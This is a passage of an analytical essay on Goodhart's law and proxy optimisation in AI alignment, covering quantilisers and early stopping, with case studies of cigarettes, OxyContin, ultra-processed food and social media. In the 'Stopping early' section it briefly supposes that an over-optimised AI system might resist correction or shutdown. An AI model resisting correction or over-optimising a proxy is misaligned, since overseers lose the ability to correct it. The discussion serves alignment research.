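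The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose depend on desire in another way, because people negotiate for what they want. A negotiated rule can bind a user who dislikes it and protect her neighbour from her, but it would change if enough people wanted something else. A standard that applied regardless of what anyone wanted would need a moral truth independent of human attitudes. Anyone who wrote it down would be relying on evolved moral judgement, and so would have to answer the evolutionary debunking arguments.

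## Whether any target survives hard optimisation

People have to put any target they choose into a form that a machine can use. They can't directly give it "what humanity would want on reflection", or even "good advice", so they have to use a proxy, such as survey answers, test results or a program that predicts people's ratings, and the machine will optimise that instead. Goodhart's law is therefore a problem for all five views.

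Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. Suppose a city wants to give grants to its best restaurants.

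- In regressional cases, the measure includes some luck. The restaurant with the highest rating probably had generous reviewers, so it is less good than its rating suggests.
- In extremal cases, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Quick service usually goes with good management, but the quickest restaurant in the city may be reheating frozen meals.
- In causal cases, the measure and the goal occur together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. Good restaurants tend to have handsome menus, but paying for handsome menus won't improve the cooking.
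- In adversarial cases, someone with other aims exploits the measure, as when an owner hears about the grants and buys fake reviews.

### A goal plus an error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a very simple model. Each option has a true value G and a measured score

M = G + ξ,

where the error ξ is unrelated to how good the option is. To optimise is to keep only the options that score at least m, and to optimise harder is to raise m.

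Let the true value be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so that an option picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose that the errors follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance of an error larger than x is then e^(−λx), and the average error is 1/λ. An option worth g reaches a threshold m above 1 only if its error is at least m − g, and the chance of that is

e^(−λ(m − g)) = e^(−λm) · e^(λg).

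The threshold appears only in e^(−λm), which is the same for every option. Raising it therefore eliminates good and bad options in equal proportion, and the average true value of the survivors stays at

1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

When the rate is 1, the average error is as large as the whole range of true values, and even the hardest possible selection yields an average true value of only 0.58. When the rate is 10, the hardest selection yields about 0.90. The machine reaches that average by keeping the top 10% of options, and selecting more strictly neither raises nor lowers it.

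The result is worse if the errors follow a power law, which makes extreme errors much more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1. To reach a threshold of 2, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 1, while a worthless option needs an error of at least 2, which is an eighth as likely. At a threshold of 11, the required errors are 10 and 11, and the worthless option is three quarters as likely to pass as the option worth 1. For any threshold m of 1.1 or more, the average true value of the options that pass is m/(2m − 1), which falls back towards 0.5 as m rises.

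| Options kept | Average true value, exponential error (rate 10) | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 1.2 million | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Both measures would look excellent in a test on ordinary options. The correlation with true value is 0.94 for the measure with exponential error and 0.96 for the one with power-law error, so the measure that fails would look slightly better.

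El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough guide to safe selection: the share of options kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half of them, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide seems overcautious in the example above, where it would stop at the top 30% although the average true value keeps improving until about the top 8%.

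If the true value and the error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), harder optimisation keeps increasing the true value on average. When the true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of s, options that score m are worth m/(1 + s²) on average. With s = 0.5, each extra point on the measure adds an average of 0.8 of a point of true value, however high the score already is. The correlation between the measure and the true value falls towards zero among the top options because their scores hardly differ, but their average true value still rises as optimisation gets harder.

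Whether a target survives hard optimisation therefore depends on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that a measure with power-law errors works very well if true values follow a power law with a sufficiently heavier tail, so that extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that extreme errors are common when a system changes the people it serves. In their simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen, and the test used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate had a true score of about 57,000, but the one with the highest test score had a true score of 986. They don't treat this toy case as strong evidence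 about real recommendation systems, but it shows that a test can correlate well with the true score and still select a very poor candidate.

### Errors that depend on the goal

These results mostly assume that errors are unrelated to true value, which is often false. A teacher who spends the year drilling pupils for the test raises their scores at the expense of their education, so the error is largest where the true value is lowest.

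Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. In the normal case, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative when large errors go with low true values. As the threshold m rises, the average true value of the survivors approaches

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error (a > b), which makes the fraction always positive. They call this outcome benign because the goal keeps rising even though the correlation disappears. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so each extra point on the measure lowers true value by a quarter of a point. A normal distribution therefore doesn't protect against a measure that mostly rewards the wrong thing.

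They also construct an example with power-law errors in which large errors come mainly from nearly worthless options. As the selection threshold m rises, the survivors' average true value falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, roughly as (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and k measures how quickly large errors become rare. The average falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, because then only an option with almost no value has much chance of producing one. With η = 1 and m = 10, the average is about 0.01 if k is 3 and 0.0001 if k is 5.

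El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that harder selection can lower the average true value of the selected options without limit, even if the errors average zero and are equally variable at every level of true value. This happens if the worst options have the most extreme errors, because those options then dominate the very top of the ranking.

### What the measure leaves out

Many measures go wrong because they leave something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that a person cares about, such as wealth and leisure. She wants more of each, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. She gives a robot a target that includes only some of these attributes.

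If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the target omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If any leisure remained, the robot could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to produce more wealth, so the state would not be final.

Let w be her wealth and l her leisure, with a sum of at most 10, and let the true value of her situation be ln w + ln l. The logarithms mean that each extra unit matters less the more she has, and that running out of either is disastrous. She starts at (w, l) = (2, 2), with a true value of 1.39. A machine that maximises only w may well improve her life at first, since there are unused resources. At (7, 3) the true value is 3.04, close to the maximum of 3.22 at (5, 5). But the machine keeps converting leisure into wealth, and once her leisure drops below about 0.42, she is worse off than when she started.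 At (9.99, 0.01) the true value is −2.30, and it falls without limit as her leisure approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four they included in the target, the total value eventually fell below its starting level.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which a fixed, incomplete target can make things arbitrarily bad. It requires that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state stays feasible and its true value stays above a given level. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth finds this condition too weak, because the damage also depends on how low the neglected attributes can go. If the law guaranteed the woman one unit of leisure, the machine would have to stop at (9, 1), where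 the true value is 2.20. She would be worse off than at (7, 3) but better off than when she started. Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes any true value that has a lower limit, and optimisation can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the target leaves out is now above its lowest level, and any possible state with that attribute at its lowest level would be worse than the present. Complete optimisation of the target then leaves us worse off than we are now. In the example, the condition holds if the guaranteed minimum of leisure is below 0.42 and fails if it is higher. Whether it holds in practice is a factual question about which losses we could not make up for. Guaranteeing a minimum level of the things that nobody can measure might do as much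 good as choosing a better target.

All this concerns the end of the optimisation process. The theorems don't establish how soon the decline begins, and Neth notes that a target may do a lot of good before then.

### How much a safe target would have to contain

One response is to put more into the target. Marklund and colleagues ask how much would be enough to avoid a catastrophe, which they define as performance far below what an idle or ignorant machine would deliver. They measure the contents of a target in bits of information about what its designer really prefers. If a machine that maximises the target perfectly is to stay above a safety threshold v, the target must contain at least

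(1/p) · D(v‖u)

bits. Here p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face and taken for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. The number u is roughly the true score that the machine would get by maximising an arbitrary target (Vₚ + σₚ/2 in their definition of catastrophe). D measures how far v is from u:

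D(v‖u) = v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)).

Suppose a friend is about to move to one of a million towns, and you are writing her a list of safe restaurants without knowing which town. She will eat at whichever restaurant in her town is highest on your list. Any one tip, however good, is probably for the wrong town, so you need a good tip for nearly every town. D corresponds to the information needed to pick out a safe restaurant, and 1/p to the number of towns.

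Suppose the best possible outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary target would yield 0.001, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable. D is then about 4 bits, and the target needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues have far more extreme numbers in mind. For a coding agent, they think specifying one acceptable history of everything the agent will observe might take terabytes, and the designer would need millions or billions of such histories in case most turned out to be impossible.

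The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The target scores only outcomes, and never the actions that lead to them.
- Nobody revises the target once the machine has started.
- The machine knows its surroundings perfectly and finds the exact maximum.
- Which outcomes are achievable has no connection with which are good.
- How good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because people judge new situations by their resemblance to old ones, and a rule such as "avoid restaurants that have failed a hygiene inspection" works in every town. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and everything in a group is equally good. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about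 equally achievable, so all the outcomes in a group will tend to be out of reach together. This is plausible for small groups of nearly identical outcomes but not for large ones. A machine can nearly always find some outcome in which nobody dies, even if it can't achieve a particular one, and if large groups like that accounted for most of what matters, the bound would be small.

Human preferences probably lie somewhere in between, with many broad rules and a great many exceptions. Language models may have learned billions of bits of information about those preferences from their training text. The theorem makes it unlikely that a short list of goals would be safe for a nearly perfect optimiser, but it doesn't rule out every learned target.

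### A measure that is close everywhere

There is a condition under which even the hardest optimisation is safe. Suppose that the measure M is never more than e away from the true value V, for any option at all. Let x* be the option that is really best, and let x̂ be the option that scores highest on the measure. Then

V(x̂) ≥ M(x̂) − e ≥ M(x*) − e ≥ V(x*) − 2e.

The first step holds because the measure overstates x̂ by at most e, the second because x̂ has the highest score, and the third because the measure understates x* by at most e. So the machine's choice is at most 2e worse than the best one. Suppose a measure of how good each care home would be for a man's mother is within 3 points of the truth on a 100-point scale. The home with the highest score is then at most 6 points worse for her than the best home, however many homes the machine compares.

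The bound also limits the claim that value is fragile, since a slightly wrong copy of our values is dangerous only if it is badly wrong somewhere. In all the failures above, the gap between the measure and the true value is unbounded. A power-law error can be any size, and the woman's wealth keeps rising while the true value of her life falls without limit. One participant in the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* concludes that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. The trouble comes from measures that fit the cases people have checked but fail on others.

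The other participant doubted this because a rough measure had once seemed to fail him on familiar ground. At 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and drifted towards light, easy books. Pages read had tracked what he cared about tolerably well for the books he chose before he began to count, but it was never a close approximation for light books. "Unfamiliar" therefore has to mean outside the range in which somebody has checked the measure. An optimiser can leave that range without doing anything strange.

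He also suggested that a trillion examples of happy people might teach a machine a concept of happiness that was right in every way that matters. He wouldn't mind if the machine decided that the people could be computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with unconscious imitations of people having fun. However, if everyone in the examples who seems to be enjoying a picnic is also conscious, the machine can't learn from them which of these facts makes the picnic good. More examples like these wouldn't help, because the machine needs cases in which only one of them is true, and people have to think of those cases before the machine creates them.

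The proof requires only that the measure doesn't overstate the chosen option by much or understate the best option by much. It still holds if the measure scores other options far too low. A designer could therefore give a low score to anything unlike the cases that people have checked. This would protect against terrible options that look wonderful, but it would also rule out unfamiliar options that are very good.

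A target that is close to the true value everywhere survives hard optimisation, but that closeness isn't always necessary. In a reply to *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one reader cited theorems showing that unlimited selection can still yield unlimited true value if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, or if both are rare and independent. Another reader objected that a badly specified target isn't the true value plus unrelated noise. It may be a different function that happens to agree with the true value in familiar cases, and then the error depends on the true value throughout. The first reader agreed that independence was the weakest part of the argument, but thought a target trained to match our values would probably share real features with them. Nobody has measured which description fits the targets that AI developers use. It would be hard to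 measure, because the extreme cases that matter almost never occur in a sample of ordinary ones.

### When a desire is itself the measure

None of these theorems shows that human desires are dangerous. Each takes some true value as given and concerns what happens when a machine pursues something else. The harm disappears if the error is zero or the target includes every attribute, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that better optimisation is then surely better for the person. Someone who thinks only faulty copies of our desires are dangerous can accept all of these theorems.

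But a desire can also be the measure. If the true value is what a woman would want on reflection, then what she buys is a measure of it, and its errors come from temptation and misunderstanding. A taste for sweetness that no longer tracks nutrition is an extremal failure. The theorems then apply to her actual desires just as they do to a restaurant's ratings. Whether they count against satisfying those desires depends on whether her reflective preferences are the right standard, which we can't settle with mathematics.

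The 2e bound raises a further problem for reflective preferences because it requires a true value for every option, including futures that nobody has imagined. If Wei Dai is right that our values may give essentially random answers about such futures, there is no true value for the measure to approximate. An external standard such as honesty may be easier to extend to new cases, but an optimiser can still satisfy a measure of it without meeting the standard. For example, Kazeev and Phan would judge business advice partly by whether the business survives, but a business can survive by cheating its suppliers.

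A machine may also fail to pursue the target it was given. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that training has three unavoidable sources of error. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, the training data are a finite sample of the situations it will face, and training stops before it finds the best version of the model. Even a machine trained on a perfect statement of what people want would therefore pursue something slightly different. The argument shows only that this difference is never exactly zero, and by the 2e bound a small difference is harmless as long as it is small everywhere.

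### Stopping early

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm, and a system past that point may be able to resist correction. They think such a failure is plausibly the default, because the conditions for a harmless outcome are narrow. The mathematics does not support so strong a claim, because it leaves open how common extreme errors are. But the limit would make sense even if the danger were only moderately likely, provided the damage would be permanent.

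The simplest limit is to stop while things are still going well. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn by trial and error. They treat Goodhart's law as the prediction that optimising a proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. Neth considers an early-stopping policy similar to one they suggest. People would let the machine optimise a target until their lives began to get worse, switch it off, improve the target and start again. They would have to notice whether true value was rising or falling, but wouldn't need to measure it exactly. Neth doubts that they always could notice, because some effects are delayed and a change might have other causes. The machine would also have to let them switch it off.

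Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the target as the machine runs. At each stage, the target would include the attributes that currently matter most and least per unit of resources, while all other attributes stayed fixed. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. The woman with too little leisure would get some back before it ran out. But as Neth objects, the designer would have to measure how much every attribute matters at every stage, and someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

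### The quantiliser

A quantiliser, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has a built-in limit on how hard it optimises. It starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans competent people would propose, ranks the plans by how well they meet the target, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1%, it picks from the top 1% of plans, weighted by how often people would propose them.

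Let γ(a) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which is zero or more. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·c(a).

The last sum is the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the plans that financial advisers propose would ruin their client. A maximiser might choose a ruinous plan every time, if ruinous plans scored highest. A quantiliser with q = 1% would choose one at most once in 1,000 times.

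The proof uses no information about the target, so it holds whether the target is a poor measure, leaves out something vital, or perfectly copies a desire that the client will come to regret. It is therefore one of the few results that protect people from faults in their own desires as well as faults in a copy of them. The protection relies on ordinary behaviour, so it offers little where ordinary behaviour is already very harmful.

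Restraint costs performance, but the first steps of optimisation bring most of the benefit. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, the trade-off is as follows:

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Greatest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10,000 times |

Narrowing a quantiliser's choice from the top 1% to the top 0.01% raises the average score by about half but allows a hundred times as much harm. If the measure's errors follow a power law, the higher scores may not mean better outcomes. In the earlier example, a quantiliser that picked from the top 8% would have done better than any more selective one.

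Quantilisers are least useful when people want something that ordinary behaviour almost never produces. If one in a trillion research plans would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantiliser with q = 1% would pick such a plan at most once in 10 billion attempts. Quantilising each step of a long plan separately doesn't solve the problem, because the increases in the risk of harm multiply. With q = 10%, five steps in a row could make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour.

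Marklund and colleagues analyse a softer limit, in which the machine gains points for its expected score on the target but loses points for departing from a baseline of uninformed behaviour. They prove that however few bits the designer supplies, there is some target and some strength of optimisation at which the machine does better than the baseline. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because the optimisation must be strong enough to achieve something but not so strong that it causes catastrophe. Their theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny. But it shows that a target can be useful to a limited machine even though a nearly perfect optimiser with the same target would cause catastrophe.

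This softer limit allows risks that a quantiliser rules out. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the departure from the baseline over all actions. If a dangerous action has a probability of one in a billion in ordinary behaviour, raising that to 1% makes it ten million times as likely. But the divergence is only about 0.2 bits, because the machine behaves normally the rest of the time. A quantiliser with q = 1% has a larger divergence, 6.6 bits, but can make the action at most a hundred times as likely. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that when a proxy's scores have a heavy tail, there is always some behaviour with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small penalty and a low true value. Developers often use this kind of penalty to keep a language model close to its original behaviour during further training.

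Competition weakens any of these limits. Suppose two investment firms use quantilisers with q = 10%. If one moves to 1%, its plans score about 50% higher and it may take the other's customers, but it also allows up to ten times as much harm. If most of that harm would fall on people outside the firm, it has little reason to hold back, and its competitor then has to follow. An agreement on a minimum value of q would remove the advantage only if inspectors could also check what each firm counts as ordinary behaviour, because a firm could obey the minimum and still take far greater risks by starting from the plans of its most reckless traders.

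## Whether people endorse what satisfied demand has brought them

Over the past 150 years, companies have become much better at finding out what people will buy and selling it to them. The history of these products gives some evidence about whether people are glad to have their desires satisfied this thoroughly, which we can't determine by mathematics.

### What would count as evidence

People who keep buying something want it in some sense, but they may still reject what it does to their lives. They may say they regret it, though saying so takes no effort and may only mean they know what a sensible person is supposed to say. They may try to give it up, which does take effort, or support a tax or ban that applies to themselves. They may also pay for something that restricts them, such as an app that locks their phone. It is hard to see why anyone would do that if their choices already matched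 their judgement. Paying to restrict oneself is probably the most convincing of these signs, though it misses people who wrongly expect to resist next time.

People can also regret a product for reasons that have little to do with their desires. It helps to separate three kinds of harm:

- **Deception.** The buyer has false beliefs about the product and would not want it if she knew the truth.
- **Temptation.** She knows the facts and thinks she should stop, but her craving wins.
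- **A collective trap.** Each person wants the product because others have it, although they would all prefer that nobody did.

A machine that told people the truth would prevent deception. In a collective trap, everyone's desires may be sensible, and the trouble comes from satisfying them one person at a time. So only cases of temptation directly test whether evolved desires are a safe target. But even in those cases the buyer herself disapproves of the product, so they are evidence against satisfying her appetites, but not against satisfying what she would want on reflection.

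### Cigarettes and a tax that smokers may welcome

In the early 1880s, a skilled worker could roll about 3,000 cigarettes a day, while the machine James Bonsack patented in 1881 could make about 120,000. Cigarettes became cheap, and with the help of advertising and safety matches, American consumption rose from 54 cigarettes per adult in 1900 to more than 4,300 in 1963. The World Health Organization now attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco.

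Some of this was deception. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the major American tobacco companies had lied to the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. But people still smoke now that nearly everyone knows it kills. About two thirds of American smokers want to quit, but few succeed in any given year. Young smokers also seem to misjudge how hard quitting will be. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites a survey of high school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then.

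Someone who accepts Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction can reply that these smokers have considered how hard quitting would be and decided it isn't worth it. Cigarette sales can't settle this, because both sides expect smokers to buy less when the price rises. But Gruber and Mullainathan saw that the two sides disagree about how a higher price makes smokers feel.

Suppose a cigarette gives a woman 10 units of pleasure at once and does 15 units of harm to her health later, and she gives anything in the future half weight. On Monday, the pleasure and harm of Tuesday's cigarette are both in the future, so she compares 5 with 7.5 and would rather not smoke it. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so she compares 10 with 7.5 and smokes. A tax that reduced the benefit by 3 units would stop her, because 7 is less than 7.5, and on Monday she would be glad of it. In Becker and Murphy's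 model, by contrast, her view of the cigarette doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday. If smoking less were better for her, she would already be doing it, so in that model a tax can only make her worse off.

To find out which is right, Gruber and Mullainathan used surveys that asked Americans between 1973 and 1998, and Canadians between 1985 and 1998, how happy they were. States and provinces had raised their cigarette taxes at different times. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to smoke from characteristics such as age, education, income and churchgoing, then checked whether a tax rise affected likely smokers differently from their neighbours. They used this estimate instead of comparing smokers with non-smokers because a tax changes who smokes.

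People likely to smoke became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. Each extra cent of tax lowered the share who called themselves unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada. Taxes on beer, petrol and general sales didn't make them happier in the same way, which suggests that the improvement didn't come just from how the government used the money.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. It implies that a 50-cent tax would reduce unhappiness among likely smokers about as much as moving them from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. Gruber and Mullainathan also calculate that cutting smoking by 60% would remove all unhappiness among American smokers, which can't be right, so something else probably inflated the estimate. Still, likely smokers in two countries seem to have been happier when higher taxes made it harder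 to get the cigarettes they craved. We would expect this if smoking is a temptation, whereas Becker and Murphy's model predicts the opposite.

### OxyContin in two groups of states

Much of the American overdose epidemic began with deception, though it looks like another case of temptation because opioid painkillers can produce cravings as strong as any.

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. The pill released a morphine-like drug over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company told doctors the pill was less open to abuse than other opioids. The company based its claim that "much less than one percent" of users became addicted on a 100-word letter to a medical journal. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

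A drug's contribution to an epidemic is hard to measure when the drug went on sale everywhere at once. Alpert and colleagues used court documents to get around this problem. Five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe drugs like OxyContin on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Before the launch, Purdue's own research found that doctors in these states had little interest in OxyContin, and recommended promoting it only in other states.

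In the years after the launch, pharmacies and hospitals in these five states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as those elsewhere. Before 1996, the five states had higher overdose death rates than the rest of the country. Soon afterwards they had lower rates, and they still did twenty years later. Alpert and colleagues estimate that if the other states had also used triplicate forms in 1996, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths between then and 2017.

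The forms do not seem to have made doctors permanently more careful. Indiana and Michigan had abandoned theirs just two years before the launch, and deaths there rose much as they did in states that had never had forms. The five states gave up their own forms by 2004 but kept their advantage. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the early marketing mattered most.

This is good evidence against blaming the epidemic on what patients wanted. People in Texas presumably disliked pain as much as people in Ohio did, and were as capable of becoming addicted. Other "deaths of despair", such as suicides, didn't diverge between the two groups of states in the same way, which is evidence against the rival explanation that economic decline and despair increased the demand for drugs.

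Craving mattered more later. In 2010, Purdue replaced the pill with one that was harder to crush, and many people who had been misusing it turned to heroin. The difference between the two groups of states then appeared in deaths from heroin and fentanyl. By then, a man who had wanted relief from back pain in 1998 might want opioids for their own sake and seek them out without any marketing. A machine that told patients the truth would have prevented much of the epidemic, but if its target was whatever people tried hardest to get, it would have kept supplying those already addicted.

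The courts have mostly dealt with the deception. In 2007 Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines for misleading advertising, and in November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement of about $7.4 billion with the company and the Sackler family, who owned it.

### Eating more without enjoying it more

Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap refined ingredients and additives. They are convenient and keep for a long time. Companies can sell foods like frozen pizza without lying about them, so these foods seem to be a purer test of appetite.

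In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live on a hospital ward for four weeks. Each ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The meals on offer contained about the same calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet they ate 508 more kilocalories a day and gained 0.9 kg, while on the unprocessed diet they lost 0.9 kg. The difference in intake shrank with time but was still 459 kilocalories a day in the second week of each diet.

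Participants didn't rate the ultra-processed food as significantly more pleasant. They also reported no difference in hunger or fullness once the researchers adjusted for how much they had eaten. If the food had been an irresistible supernormal stimulus, they would probably have noticed. They may simply have eaten it too fast. They ate the ultra-processed meals more quickly, perhaps because the food was softer, and excluding drinks it had about 85% more calories per gram. The diet also contained slightly less protein, so people may have eaten more of everything to get enough. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain up to half of the difference in intake.

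If this is right, people overate more because they didn't feel full soon enough than because cravings overcame their judgement. That is still an evolutionary mismatch, since our sense of fullness evolved with food that took longer to chew. It also casts some doubt on the view that getting what we want is good for us, because these people ate 500 extra kilocalories a day and got no more enjoyment from them.

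Later trials support parts of this account. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) compared two ultra-processed diets whose textures made people eat faster or slower, and found that eating speed affected how much they ate over two weeks. So a manufacturer could make ultra-processed food that people are less likely to overeat. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* reanalyses Hall's data and suggests that people have a "nutritional intelligence" that guides them when their food is unprocessed.

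Other trials have made the general case against ultra-processed food less clear. In *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, Louie (2026) reviews the four trials that directly compared ultra-processed with less processed food, and thinks commentators have overstated the results.

| Trial | Participants | Time on each diet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 20 adults | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food, with weight gain |
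| Japan, 2024 | 9 men | 1 week | 814 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food, and 1.1 kg more weight gained |
| England, 2025 | 55 adults | 8 weeks | Weight loss on both diets, but about twice as much on less processed food |
| Denmark, 2025 | 43 men | 3 weeks | No significant difference in calories eaten, but weight loss on unprocessed food |

Louie's main objection is that the diets differed in much more than processing. In the Danish trial, for example, the unprocessed diet had nearly four times as much fibre. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* adds that nobody checked objectively whether those men ate only what the researchers gave them.

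The English trial is the most relevant to what people endorse. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* reports that both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. People lost 1.05% of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06% on the minimally processed one. But according to Louie, nobody dropped out while on the ultra-processed diet, whereas 18% did while on the minimally processed one, even though the researchers delivered all the meals free. All the participants had a body mass index of 25 or more, and many presumably hoped to lose weight. Some may have found the minimally processed food unpleasant, or a nuisance to prepare and eat. A machine that chose between the diets by how many people stuck to them would have picked the one that was worse for weight loss.

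Researchers who study whole populations are more confident that these foods do harm. *Ultra-processed foods and human health* (2025), part of a series *The Lancet* published that November, concludes from decades of surveys and sales data that ultra-processed foods are displacing traditional diets around the world and making people's diets worse. ISER's *Ultra-processed foods, corporate power and global health*, a summary by one of the series' contributors, cites studies that link a high intake to obesity, type 2 diabetes, depression and early death. Such studies can't easily separate the effects of the food from those of the poverty or lack of time that leads people to buy it. They also measure health rather than regret, and a person could know the risks and still think the food is worth it.

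### Paying to be locked out of an app

Researchers have asked more directly whether people endorse their use of social media. Before the American elections of 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those who had asked for less than $102 to do it. Leaving Facebook gave people an extra hour a day, left them knowing less about the news, and raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

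So people wanted $100 to give up Facebook, even though it was making them very slightly less happy. They may have misjudged its effect on them, or valued the news and contact with friends for reasons other than happiness. After the four weeks, those who had left went on using Facebook less than the others and put a lower value on it. This suggests that some of their attachment came from using it, and that surveys of current users overstate how much people would miss it.

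In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a later experiment designed to measure temptation. In 2020, they installed an app that recorded screen time on the phones of about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks they paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and this group used social media 56 minutes a day less. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using it 12 minutes a day less, so the habit had weakened.

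Other participants could set daily limits on each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 48 minutes a day (31%) less if they had no problems with self-control.

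The averages conceal wide variation, with temptation accounting for less than 10 minutes a day among 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes among 13%. In a survey at the start, about 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The researchers also guided people through setting the limits, and they acknowledge that just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. But participants consistently underestimated their future phone use, so some who didn't want limits may have needed them.

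Even if the estimate is right, people would still choose in advance to spend about two thirds as much time on social media as they do now. Allcott and colleagues value the harm from temptation at around $20 billion a year across American users. They put the net benefit of each large platform to its users at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. By these estimates, people regret a good deal of their use but are much better off with social media than without it.

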